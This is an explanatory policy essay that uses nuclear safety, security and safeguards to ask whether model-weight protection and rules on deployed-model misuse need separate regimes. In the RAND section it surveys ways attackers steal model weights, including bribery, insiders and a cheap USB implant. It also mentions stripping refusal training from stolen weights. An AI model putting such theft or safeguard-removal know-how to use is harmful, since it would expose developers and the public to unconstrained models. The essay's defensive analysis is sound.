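# Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards as a Model for Dividing AI Security

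## What are nuclear safety, security and safeguards, and what would be divided in AI?

Nuclear governance is the set of treaties, standards, national laws and inspections that countries use to try to avoid the worst effects of nuclear technology while still using it. It has three main tasks. Nuclear safety means preventing accidents at nuclear facilities and limiting their consequences. Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, uses to verify that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Each task has its own international agreements and, to a large extent, its own specialists.

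Companies that develop advanced AI have two tasks that seem separable. They must keep outsiders from stealing a model's files, and they must keep authorized users from doing harm with the model. Legislators could write one set of rules for both tasks or a set for each. Nuclear governance is a natural precedent to examine because it has divided its work by purpose into distinct regimes for decades. A regime is the set of treaties, standards, authorities and checks that serve one regulatory purpose.

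### One plant, three kinds of harm

The three nuclear tasks differ in who, if anyone, intends the harm. Safety deals with harm that nobody intends, security with harm by thieves or saboteurs, and safeguards with harm by the state that lawfully holds the material.

Suppose a plant turns plutonium powder into mixed oxide fuel (MOX), a blend of plutonium and uranium for power reactors, in a country that has promised under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons never to build a nuclear weapon. This plant is a better example than an ordinary power station. The International Nuclear Safety Group, an expert panel that advises the IAEA, explained in *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010) that the main security concern at power stations is sabotage. Theft matters much less there, except at stations that use fresh MOX.

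A technician at the plant misreads a label and puts too much plutonium into a single container. A chain reaction starts and irradiates everyone in the room. This is an accident, which the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) defines as "any unintended event", including operating errors and equipment failures, whose actual or potential consequences for radiation protection are not negligible. To guard against accidents, safety rules limit how much a container may hold and require shielding, alarms and training.

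Nuclear security, in the IAEA's glossary, deals with "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts", such as an employee in debt stealing two kilograms of plutonium. For unirradiated plutonium, two kilograms is where Category I begins, the top of the scale that the IAEA uses to decide how heavily a site must guard its material. The Safety Group stressed that security events, unlike earthquakes, are caused by people who intend to get round the protective measures. Guards therefore plan against a design basis threat, which describes an opponent with a stated number of attackers, weapons and inside helpers.

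Then a government minister instructs the plant's director to send several kilograms to a military laboratory and record them as processing losses. The guards find the paperwork in order and open the gate. This is diversion, which the *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines broadly. For a country like this one, it means removing nuclear material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Because of that last phrase, inspectors do not have to find a bomb to conclude that material was diverted.

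Better fences cannot stop a government from misusing its own nuclear material. Nuclear security covers "unauthorized" acts, and a government can authorise whatever it likes on its own territory, so somebody from outside has to check. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) describe the safeguards system as "essentially a verification system", in which the IAEA tests whether a state has kept its undertakings. Inspectors compare records with material but do not physically stop its removal, and the IAEA relies on the risk of early detection to deter governments from diverting it. Inspectors' seals and cameras may reveal a theft, as the IAEA's Safety Group pointed out, but preventing theft is not their purpose.

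Safeguards also have a different chain of accountability from safety and security. In safety and security, a national authority supervises the company that runs the plant. The IAEA publishes standards and guidance in both fields and sends a review team when a state asks for one, but it has no mandatory oversight role. It has a legal right to inspect only under a safeguards agreement, according to *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023), a joint report by the IAEA's advisory groups on the two subjects.

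Asking who causes the harm helps tell these fields apart, but only imperfectly. The IAEA acknowledges that there is no "exact distinction" between safety and security, and it treats safety as concerned with harm from radiation whatever the cause. For example, preventing a saboteur from blowing a hole in the plant's ventilation system is a job for security, but if the saboteur succeeds, filters that engineers installed for accidents limit how much plutonium reaches the nearest town. Safeguards are more clearly separate. The IAEA excludes the protection of material for reasons of non-proliferation from both its safety standards and its security guidance.

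### What an AI developer has to protect

A large AI model is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs the model on enormous collections of text and other data and gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The final weights determine what the model can do.

Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). These prices are old, but the gap between them shows how much a thief could save. Somebody who copies the weights avoids paying for training and doesn't have to collect the data or do the research. The thief still needs computers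 and the model's architecture, the design into which the weights fit. RAND judged the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and thought an attacker might infer it from them.

Deployment is the step at which a developer puts a model into use. Developers commonly keep the weights on computers they control and offer access through an application programming interface (API), so users send in questions and receive only the answers. One developer quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* said it offers outsiders an API because the weights "remain controlled". Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody needs to steal the weights of these open-weight models, and RAND left them out of its study because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

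An API also lets the developer limit misuse. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, check who holds an account, and monitor how customers behave. These misuse protections constrain only people who have to go through the developer. A thief who runs stolen weights on private machines avoids the filters, account checks and monitoring. Refusal training remains in the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove such protections and redistribute an unconstrained version.

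There are two tasks, and completing one does not complete the other. Weight protection means stopping anyone from stealing, leaking or altering the weights. Deployment rules are standards for how people may use a model they can lawfully access, and for preventing and detecting its abuse. Even perfect weight protection would not stop a customer from persuading a chatbot to explain how to culture a pathogen, because the customer never needs the weights.

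People who study AI security already separate protecting model weights from preventing misuse. RAND considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and expressly excluded the misuse of legitimate APIs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' plans for managing severe risks, grades the two tasks separately. It placed one company's plan to make its weights "extremely difficult" for outsiders to steal under containment, and the company's refusals and output filters under deployment. The company scored 13% on deployment, partly because it had listed measures that it "might" use without committing to them.

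The line is less clear, however, for distillation and know-how. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, and so can obtain much of what a thief wants while using the API like any other customer. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers know-how, the methods that make AI systems better. These methods sit in source code, documents and people's heads, and an employee could give some of them away in a short conversation. Weights, by contrast, can be treated as one digital object with a boundary around it, which is much of why separate rules for them seem practical.

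The abusive customer also doesn't fit neatly into any of the nuclear tasks. The customer means harm, as a thief does, but has lawful access. That makes the situation a little like diversion, except that the wrongdoer is a private person whose account the developer can close, not a sovereign state. The harm also comes from a system in normal operation, which is where safety engineers usually look for trouble. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates malicious use from malfunctions, which include unreliable behaviour and loss of control over AI systems. Malfunctions more closely resemble a nuclear accident. Rules for deployed models may have to deal with both malfunctions and malicious use.

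### The two meanings of "safeguards"

AI companies and the IAEA mean different things by "safeguards". The IAEA uses the word for the technical means by which it verifies that states have kept their promises. In AI it covers almost any protective measure around a model. *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) applies it to layers of protection against both misuse and malfunction in training, deployment and later monitoring.

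"Safeguards" means different things in AI and nuclear policy, even when the AI safeguards concern nuclear weapons. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. In preliminary tests on artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, but on real traffic it flagged some harmless discussions of events in the Middle East. Anthropic calls such tools safeguards, but they involve no state declarations or accounting for nuclear material. Anthropic uses the classifier to monitor its customers, whereas IAEA inspectors monitor a government on behalf of other governments.

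"Misuse" also has different meanings in the two fields. For an AI company, it means that a user obtains harmful help. For the IAEA, it means an act by a state at a declared facility, such as secretly putting uranium targets into an inspected reactor to make undeclared plutonium. "Containment" is the structure that holds in radioactive material at a power plant, but in the review of company frameworks it is the effort to keep model weights from being stolen. The shared word "safeguards" therefore does not show that nuclear and AI safeguards are comparable.

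### Four degrees of division

Does the division between nuclear safety, security and safeguards support one set of rules for protecting model weights and another for how people use and abuse deployed models? The answer depends largely on how separate the two sets would be. A government can divide two tasks to four degrees. It can give them separate objectives, write separate standards, appoint separate regulators, or join separate treaties.

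Nuclear practice does not divide all four to the same degree. The IAEA's basic texts on safety and security share the ultimate aim of protecting people, society and the environment. Their objectives differ only at a lower level, where safety deals with accidents and security with malicious acts. Safeguards have a separate aim, which is to verify promises. Standards are more divided. The IAEA publishes its safety standards and its security guidance in two series, with five specialised committees for safety and one for security. A task force of its advisers sketched a merger of the two series in 2009, but this had not happened by 2023, when the IAEA's advisory groups argued that a common drafting process would probably work better and cost less. They also cautioned that merging the basic texts would not be a simple fix, because states would still need the more prescriptive material on security.

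National regulators do not all follow this pattern. According to the same report, Canada, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States each give safety, security and safeguards to a single national body. Australia and France use two, one for safety and another for security and the control of nuclear material. Treaties separate the three tasks, with different agreements for accidents, physical protection and verification. A single regulator in Canada or the United Kingdom therefore works under several treaties, and this seems to be accepted in both countries.

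Each degree of division therefore needs its own evidence in AI. Theft and abuse are different harms, which is enough to justify separate objectives. Separate standards are justified only if the protective measures differ so much that one document would serve both badly. A second regulator is harder to justify, since the British and American examples suggest that one authority can apply quite different rulebooks. The case for a second would have to rest on something like secrecy, scarce expertise or a conflict of interest. Evidence that guarding weights calls for specialists in espionage would be a good argument for a separate standard, but not yet for a new agency. A treaty makes sense only where states need promises from one another that domestic law cannot supply.

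## Why did the three nuclear regimes develop separately?

The three regimes developed separately because governments added one agreement after another, without designing them as a set. The IAEA's founders had given much of the work to that one agency. Most of the later agreements responded to a shock, such as a run of hijackings or a reactor explosion, and covered little else. Officials have since had chances to combine the regimes but have mostly declined them.

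### A single agency with mixed duties

Safeguards came first. Fischer (2007), who helped negotiate the IAEA's founding treaty and then worked at the agency for decades, traced them to November 1945, when the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share atomic science only once acceptable and reciprocal safeguards were possible. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency, chiefly to shrink the American and Soviet stocks of bomb material until neither side had enough for a knock-out blow. Fischer recalled in *Looking back* that this aim was out of reach by the time the agency opened in 1957.

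The agency's founding treaty, the Statute, which 81 countries approved in October 1956, combines the three tasks. Under an article headed "Agency safeguards", the agency may examine a reactor's design to check that it will serve no military purpose, meets health and safety standards, and will allow inspectors to do their work. The same inspectors look for military use and for breaches of the health and safety rules. Another article requires the agency to protect nuclear material in its own stores against theft, sabotage, forcible seizure and "hazards of the weather". The Statute also specifies that the agency's "staff" includes guards.

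These powers applied only to projects that the IAEA assisted and activities that governments asked it to inspect. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* says that by 1958 the political climate had changed so much that the agency could not begin some of its main tasks. The combined inspectorate was therefore never tried on the scale that the drafters intended, so its decline is not evidence that it worked badly.

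### An agreement for each alarm

In the 1960s the main worry was that more countries would build the bomb. France became a nuclear power in 1960 and China in 1964. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union began to seek agreement on arms control. Safeguards under the Statute chiefly covered individual plants or supplies of fuel, so a government could run an uninspected plant beside an inspected one. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968) closed much of this gap, because countries without nuclear weapons agreed to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In 1972 the IAEA published a model for the safeguards agreements as information circular INFCIRC/153.

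At this point safeguards lost their connection with safety. Both the treaty and the model agreement limit inspections to the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that nuclear material does not go into nuclear explosives. The narrow wording probably made the treaty easier to accept, since governments had to open their plants to foreigners for only one purpose. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA added a model protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but still only to check for weapons work.

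Theft took longer to become an international subject. Governments regarded guarding nuclear material as their own business and kept the details confidential. Then airline hijackings and other terrorist attacks made nuclear specialists fear that terrorists would steal material, according to Bufford's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and the 2005 Amendment* (2022). The IAEA circulated a booklet of recommendations in March 1972 and issued an updated version, INFCIRC/225, in 1975. Serious concern in the United States began at about the same time, according to Myre and de Montmollin's *Physical Protection*. Their employer, Sandia National Laboratories, had spent many years developing ways to protect weapons, and it extended its special vehicles and convoy procedures to shipments of other sensitive materials. INFCIRC/225 at first covered only theft, but by its fifth revision,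 in 2011, it also covered sabotage.

INFCIRC/225 was not binding, which was a problem for shipments that passed from one country's guards to another's. Governments therefore adopted the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material in 1979. Its detailed duties applied to international transport. The parties also recognised that material within their own borders needed protection, but did not specify how to provide it. At a review conference in 1992, they declared themselves satisfied with the text. Bufford suggests that governments at the time worried more about states acquiring nuclear weapons than about terrorists acquiring material, and that work on updating INFCIRC/225 may have made them less willing to change the convention.

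They remained satisfied for about five years. After the Soviet Union broke up, several well-publicised smuggling cases renewed interest in physical protection, and the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member states, discussed an amendment in 1997. The attacks of 11 September 2001 led the agency's governing bodies to speed up their work on security. In 2005 governments adopted an amendment that extends the binding duties to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use and storage. It also requires parties to criminalise sabotage and smuggling.

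Two other measures from those years deal with terrorists more directly. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to maintain border controls and law enforcement against trafficking in weapons of mass destruction and related materials. The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, adopted in 2005, requires its parties to punish such acts.

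The 2005 amendment could not take effect until two-thirds of the convention's parties had ratified it. That threshold rose from 75 countries to about 100 as more joined the convention. Only 42 had ratified by 2010, and the amendment entered into force in May 2016, almost eleven years after its adoption. In 2025 the IAEA counted 138 parties to the amendment and 165 to the convention.

Safety guidance, by contrast, appeared almost at once. The IAEA had issued eight sets of recommendations by the end of 1961. But governments resisted anything compulsory. When the agency began a series of reactor safety codes in 1974, the Board decided that the codes would only be recommendations. Some people even suspected that they were a disguised attempt to impose American standards on the French and German nuclear industries, though Fischer called this unfounded.

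In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Sigvard Eklund, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), proposed one convention on promptly notifying other countries of an accident and another on mutual assistance. The IAEA's Board of Governors rejected both and settled for guidelines. In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material across borders, and the outside world did not know for two days. Governments adopted both conventions later that year.

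Those two agreements deal with the aftermath of an accident. The Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) addresses the safety of nuclear power plants, and a 1997 convention covers spent fuel and radioactive waste. The group that drafted the 1994 convention left out references to the IAEA's codes because it feared making standards permanent when they would need to change.

Fischer concluded that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance when things went well and gave it more to do when they went badly. He was an insider writing in an anniversary history that the agency published, but Eklund's two conventions support his conclusion, since governments rejected the idea in 1979 and accepted it in 1986.

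### What each regime can require of a state

The agreements differ in what they oblige a government to do, and even more in whether anybody from outside may check.

| Instrument | Adopted or published | In force | Legal force | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | 1956 | 1957 | Binding on members | Inspection of assisted projects, or where a state asks |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 1970 | Binding | IAEA inspection, under a separate agreement with each state |
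| INFCIRC/153 | 1972 | Varies by state | Model text, binding once a state concludes an agreement | IAEA inspection |
| INFCIRC/225 | 1975 | Not applicable | Recommendation | Advisory mission on request |
| Physical protection convention | 1979 | 1987 | Binding, mainly for international transport | Review conference, no inspection |
| Early notification convention | 1986 | 1986 | Binding | No inspection |
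| Assistance convention | 1986 | 1987 | Binding | No inspection |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 1994 | 1996 | Binding | Periodic review by the other parties |
| Spent fuel and waste convention | 1997 | 2001 | Binding | Periodic review by the other parties |
| Nuclear terrorism convention | 2005 | 2007 | Binding | No inspection |
| Amendment on facilities and sabotage | 2005 | 2016 | Binding | Review conference, no inspection |

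According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2020), an American non-profit, the physical protection convention and its amendment are the only binding international agreements that require countries to protect nuclear material and facilities. But a party to them does not have to let foreign officials inspect its security measures, because the IAEA's right to inspect comes only from safeguards agreements.

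The IAEA's own safety and security publications are all voluntary, but the safety series has higher standing. Both series have three tiers, and the second tier consists of "requirements" in the safety series but only "recommendations" in the security series, which the IAEA did not start until 2006. The Board of Governors approves all safety requirements, on the advice of a Commission on Safety Standards that sits above five specialised committees. For example, the Board approved revised transport rules on 21 November, according to the World Nuclear Transport Institute, an industry body (WNTI, 2025). In the security series, the Board approves only the top document. A deputy director general approves the rest, on the advice of the single security committee.

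Security guidance therefore has less political backing than safety requirements when it reaches states, although the IAEA's advisory groups consider the two equally valuable. The groups observed that the parties put more effort into the safety process, and saw this as a possible sign that both processes need reform.

### The merger proposed in 2009

In 2009, a joint task force of the IAEA's security advisers and the Commission on Safety Standards sketched a merger of the two series under a single "Commission on Safety and Security Standards", with a new set of committees below it. As a smaller, nearer-term step, it proposed that people writing safety and security texts consult one another and review drafts for points where the two subjects meet.

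The IAEA carried out the smaller part. It now has a process for coordinated drafting, an internal committee that looks for overlaps, and a Nuclear Security Guidance Committee open to any member state. WNTI (2019) reported that in 2019 the guidance committee wanted to explore a single joint publication on managing the interfaces, which was to be "high-level, strategic" and tightly focused, far short of a merger of the series.

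Six years later the committee's members agreed to keep the safety and security frameworks "separate but coordinated" and proposed joint sessions with the safety committees, according to WNTI's *Chair's report* (2025). The IAEA is now rewriting its four top-tier security texts together, which the committee approved at the end of 2024, according to NTI's *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS* (2025). The work was still open to suggestions in March 2026, when NTI (2026) published its suggestions. The rewrite would have been a convenient time to start merging the two frameworks, so a merger appears to have been set aside for now.

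### Why the division arose and why it lasted

The regimes have different opponents, which is a good reason for two kinds of inspection but a weaker one for separate institutions. IAEA inspectors look for missing material and leave the fences, locks and guards to others (Bunn, Steinhausler and Zaitseva, 2001). But the opponents were just as different in 1956, when the IAEA Statute gave one group of inspectors two jobs.

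The boundary between security and safeguards also shifted later. In 2001 the IAEA's physical protection office, headed by Nilsson (2001), was part of its Department of Safeguards. The Acronym Institute noted that people in the United States commonly used "domestic safeguards" for protection and accounting together, while officials often spoke of "security and safeguards" as two things. *The French Touch of the 3S Concept* (Vial, 2021) describes how France has separate authorities for security and safeguards but uses one central set of nuclear accounts for both.

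The IAEA's advisory groups say that the need for confidentiality limited contact between countries on physical protection, and that this is partly why no international guidance appeared until 1972. Confidentiality also affects national laws. Vial, deputy head of the French safeguards authority, calls transparency the key word of France's safety laws, whereas confidentiality is an important part of the country's security rules, which are in the Defence Code.

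But secrecy cannot explain the whole division. Although a site has to hide its guard plan and the threat it expects, the general principles of protection can be public, and the IAEA publishes them. Safeguards inspectors also see commercially sensitive information, which the Statute forbids the agency's staff to disclose. Governments can evidently arrange for foreigners to handle confidential information when they want an inspection badly enough. The advisory groups even think that people in nuclear security share too little information, and that this weakens protection.

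National sovereignty better explains the differences in legal force. Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, found that states negotiating early schemes for nuclear control protected their economic and political independence by setting aside measures that seemed desirable. After Three Mile Island, France, West Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom all insisted that national authorities were ultimately responsible for safety. France today considers nuclear security the "exclusive competence of each State". Governments presumably tolerate safeguards inspectors because each wants the others inspected, whereas a poorly guarded store of nuclear material or a poorly run reactor could seem like a domestic problem until smugglers or fallout crossed a border. But sovereignty does not explain why safety and security are separate, since governments claim both as national matters.

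What each agreement covered depended largely on what had just alarmed governments, which helps explain why the three regimes developed separately. It is also why no worldwide treaty required protection against sabotage at nuclear plants until 2016. Vial writes that international rules on safeguards, safety and security developed independently and in that order. This is right for guidance, but binding treaties on security came before those on safety. Governments adopted the physical protection convention seven years before the first convention after Chernobyl.

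An alarm does not determine the form of the response, though. As concern about terrorism grew, governments also agreed a code of conduct for radioactive sources, the sealed materials that hospitals and industry use. The code covers both safety and security, and more than 140 states have made a political commitment to follow it. Combining the two was clearly possible, at least in a document without legal force. Old alarms also cannot explain why the members of the security committee deliberately chose in 2025 to keep the frameworks separate. Sovereignty and timing seem to explain most of how the regimes took shape, while the difference between accidents, thieves and governments gives officials a defensible reason to keep the separation they inherited.

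### How much a designer can infer

Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the instruments against the spread of nuclear weapons were the ones states were willing to agree on, not the most foolproof ones. The existence of three regimes is therefore poor evidence that three is the right number.

The regimes' survival is slightly stronger evidence for keeping them separate. When the IAEA began to promote a joint approach, French officials reconsidered their arrangements and chose to keep three authorities, with links between them. The security committee's members also knew both systems well when they decided against closer union. But people who run separate systems have their own reasons to keep them, and rewriting two long series of standards would be expensive. Better evidence would come from comparing, for instance, how often material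 goes missing or plants fail inspections in countries with one regulator and in countries with several.

The treaties do support the more modest claim that governments can bind themselves on one task while they are still unwilling to do so on another. Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not have to wait for a convention on reactor safety, which took until 1994. But agreeing on one task at a time also let omissions last. The binding duties of the physical protection convention did not cover sabotage at nuclear plants until 37 years after its adoption. A law on protecting model weights might likewise pass quickly after a serious theft because it left out deployed models, but its drafters should then expect that omission to last.

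## How does physical protection work, and do model weights resemble nuclear material?

Physical protection, the part of nuclear security that guards material and facilities against theft and sabotage, is the obvious model for a law on protecting model weights. Both tasks involve keeping a valuable object inside a boundary when other people want to take it out. Nuclear planners have worked for half a century on how to combine alarms, barriers and guards. Their methods will help AI developers only where model weights are similar enough to nuclear material.

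### What to guard, and against whom

Planners begin by grading the material. The IAEA sorts it into three categories by type and quantity, and Category I gets the heaviest guard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reprints the scale in its regulations, as *Appendix M to Part 110*. These are the main thresholds for unirradiated material:

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
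|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, enrichment 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, enrichment 10% to under 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235, enrichment above natural but under 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

Uranium-235 is the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share of the uranium. The masses in the table are for uranium-235 alone, so at 20% enrichment the 5 kg threshold corresponds to 25 kg of uranium. Ordinary power-station fuel, at about 5%, stays in Category III no matter how much a site holds. These thresholds differ from the "significant quantities" that safeguards inspectors use, which estimate how much material a state would need for a bomb.

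The scale is practical because technicians can measure a material's type and quantity, which are reasonable proxies for how dangerous it is. The IAEA calls matching protection to consequences in this way a graded approach.

Next, the planners need to know what kind of attackers to prepare for, which the government describes in the design basis threat. For the earlier MOX plant, the attackers might be six people with rifles and explosives, helped by an employee who knows where the cameras point. Every design basis threat includes an insider, according to John Matter's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a text for an international training course. The attackers may also be hackers. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025) covers "blended" attacks, in which, for instance, some attackers send false pictures to the alarm station while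 others climb the fence.

The design basis threat defines how much protection is enough by describing the attackers an operator must be able to stop. The regulator can then test whether the operator's protection would stop them. The operator is not solely responsible for stopping a stronger attacker, such as a foreign army.

### A race against the guards

A protection system has to detect attackers, delay them and respond. Detection begins when a sensor is triggered and ends when somebody at the alarm station works out why. The IAEA calculates the chance of detection by multiplying the chances that each of these steps succeeds. If a fence sensor picks up 90% of climbers and the operator correctly identifies 80% of those alarms, the chance of detection is 72%. Delay is the time that fences, doors and vault walls add to the attack. To respond, guards must reach the attackers before they finish,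 which the IAEA calls interruption, and then stop them or make them give up, which it calls neutralization.

An alarm is useful only if the guards can arrive before the attackers finish. Matter calls this the principle of timely detection. The critical detection point is the last alarm on a route that still leaves the guards enough time.

Suppose thieves try to break into the plutonium vault at the MOX plant, and the guards take six and a half minutes to arrive after an alarm. The figures in this example are invented.

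| Thieves' step | Time it takes | Chance of an alarm as it starts | Time the thieves still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the fence | 0.5 min | 50% | 9 min |
| Cross the yard | 0.5 min | None | 8.5 min |
| Break through the door | 2 min | 80% | 8 min |
| Cut into the vault | 4 min | 90% | 6 min |
| Carry the plutonium off the site | 2 min | None | 2 min |

Guards arrive in time if they set out at the fence or door alarm, but half a minute late if they set out at the vault alarm. The door is therefore the critical detection point, and the vault sensor, although the best on the route, does not improve the chance of interrupting the thieves. The probability that the thieves pass both the fence and the door undetected is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the chance of interruption is 90%.

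If the vault's steel took a minute longer to get through, the thieves would still need seven minutes when the vault alarm went off. All three alarms would then go off in time, and the chance of interruption would rise to 99%. Making the fence take a minute longer to climb would leave the chance at 90%. Designers therefore try to put alarms far from the target and barriers close to it.

Sabotage is harder to interrupt because saboteurs don't have to carry anything out. If they could finish as soon as the vault opened, they would need two minutes less than the thieves. The door alarm would then come too late, and the chance of interruption would fall to 50%.

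If the guards win 80% of the fights they arrive for, thieves on this route fail 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). But the plant is only as secure as its worst route. If thieves who go through the loading bay would fail only 40% of the time, the figure for the plant is 40%, and strengthening the front door would waste money. The IAEA therefore recommends "balanced protection", so that attackers meet comparably effective measures whichever route they take.

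These calculations are less exact than they look. Their inputs come from tests of sensors and barriers where possible, and otherwise from simulations or expert judgement. Matter's course multiplied the probability of interruption by the probability of neutralization for teaching purposes, but called the method "now-discredited". Working analysts instead simulate an attack in detail or stage a mock attack with real guards.

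The race is also a poor model of theft by a patient insider. A technician who took 50 grams of plutonium a week would have a Category I quantity in 40 weeks without cutting through a door. Plants guard against this kind of theft with radiation detectors, a rule that two people must be present, and regular accounting for the material.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the closest equivalent for AI. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry, government and elsewhere, and lists 38 ways somebody could steal weights. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting out-of-date software or guessing passwords. Others are bribery, extortion, placing a spy among job applicants, picking up stray signals from equipment, armed break-in and even military takeover. Some of the tools are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give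 an attacker full remote control of a device.

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes and defined a security level for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
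| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying difficult, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on the rate of output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on an isolated network except in production use, protection for key staff, eight independent layers |

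Confidential computing uses hardware that shields data while a processor is working on it. Without it, an intruder who controlled the machine could read the weights from memory while the model was running, however well the developer had encrypted the stored copy. The most capable class of attacker is a state operation comparable to a thousand specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

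The five classes serve much the same purpose as a design basis threat, and requiring stronger protection against stronger attackers resembles the nuclear graded approach. Like nuclear planners, RAND is concerned with the weakest route, and it warns that extra spending against hackers does not make up for poor protection against bribery or burglary.

In nuclear security, the government specifies the attacker that an operator has to defeat. RAND's levels are options to choose from, and RAND stresses that they do not imply what security any particular model requires. A law could turn them into something like a design basis threat by assigning a level to each class of model, but legislators would have to decide for themselves which level each class needs.

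The evidence is also less firm than in nuclear security. An engineer can time how long a trained team takes to cut through a door, but RAND's estimates of which attackers could use which routes are rough averages of expert opinion on a scale from one to five. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At higher levels, some thought that SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. A regulator could defend a requirement for SL2 fairly easily, but a legal requirement for SL4 would rest on a contested list of measures.

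Attackers can also try to steal model weights more often than nuclear material, because a foreign hacker who fails can usually start again the next day, while people who raid a plutonium store risk being shot and rarely get a second try. RAND's scores are for a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of a theft rises with the number of attempts. If ten groups each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65%.

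Neither system protects much against the government of the country where the asset is held. RAND mostly assumed a foreign attacker and expected developers to have a significantly harder time against intelligence services using state power in their own country. In nuclear governance, safeguards inspectors are responsible for the equivalent problem.

### Where developers stand in late 2026

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. It thought that developing and installing this equipment might take about five years. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for SL5 data centers that run finished models, and concludes that developers could build them today with proven technology. The design divides the computers into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data pass in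 only one direction. It also aims to stop attackers from altering the weights, a threat that RAND left out of its 2024 study and the closest thing to sabotage in weight protection.

Such a building would be poorly suited to running a popular chatbot because it would have few outside connections, software that doesn't change, and tight limits on who could enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and suggests detailed design and prototypes as the next step. At least for some uses, the remaining obstacles to SL5 are therefore the inconvenience and the need to build the facility, rather than missing technology.

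There is less evidence about the protection developers already have. In its 2026 study of know-how, RAND wrote that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. It also thought they could probably begin on the third level, which includes insider threat programmes and divided networks. Those levels are for protecting know-how, but they build on the levels for protecting weights.

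*AI Security Priorities* suggests that most developers are still some way from the higher security levels. Experts consulted for the paper ranked confidential computing fourth among the field's most important tasks, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth. RAND assigned measures like these to SL4 and SL5, and they would be unlikely to rank so high if most developers already had them. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, so they stand to benefit if more security work seems necessary. But RAND had already named confidential computing as an urgent priority in 2024, when it was not yet ready for production.

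The same experts said that AI companies face state threats that none of them can deal with alone. They proposed that governments share classified intelligence with developers and help pay for protection that makes no commercial sense. RAND also thought that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. This is close to the nuclear arrangement, in which the operator guards the plant but the state defines the threat and accepts part of the burden.

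### The record of weight theft

Few leaks of model weights are publicly known. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably a second, whose weights had leaked permanently. The first was Meta's LLaMA, whose weights somebody posted online in March 2023 after Meta had given them to selected researchers. The second was a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

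In nuclear terms, both leaks were insider cases. The developers had already given copies of the weights to people outside their companies, so nobody had to break into a data centre. Stronger protection of the developers' own servers would not have prevented either leak, but giving outsiders access only through an API would have.

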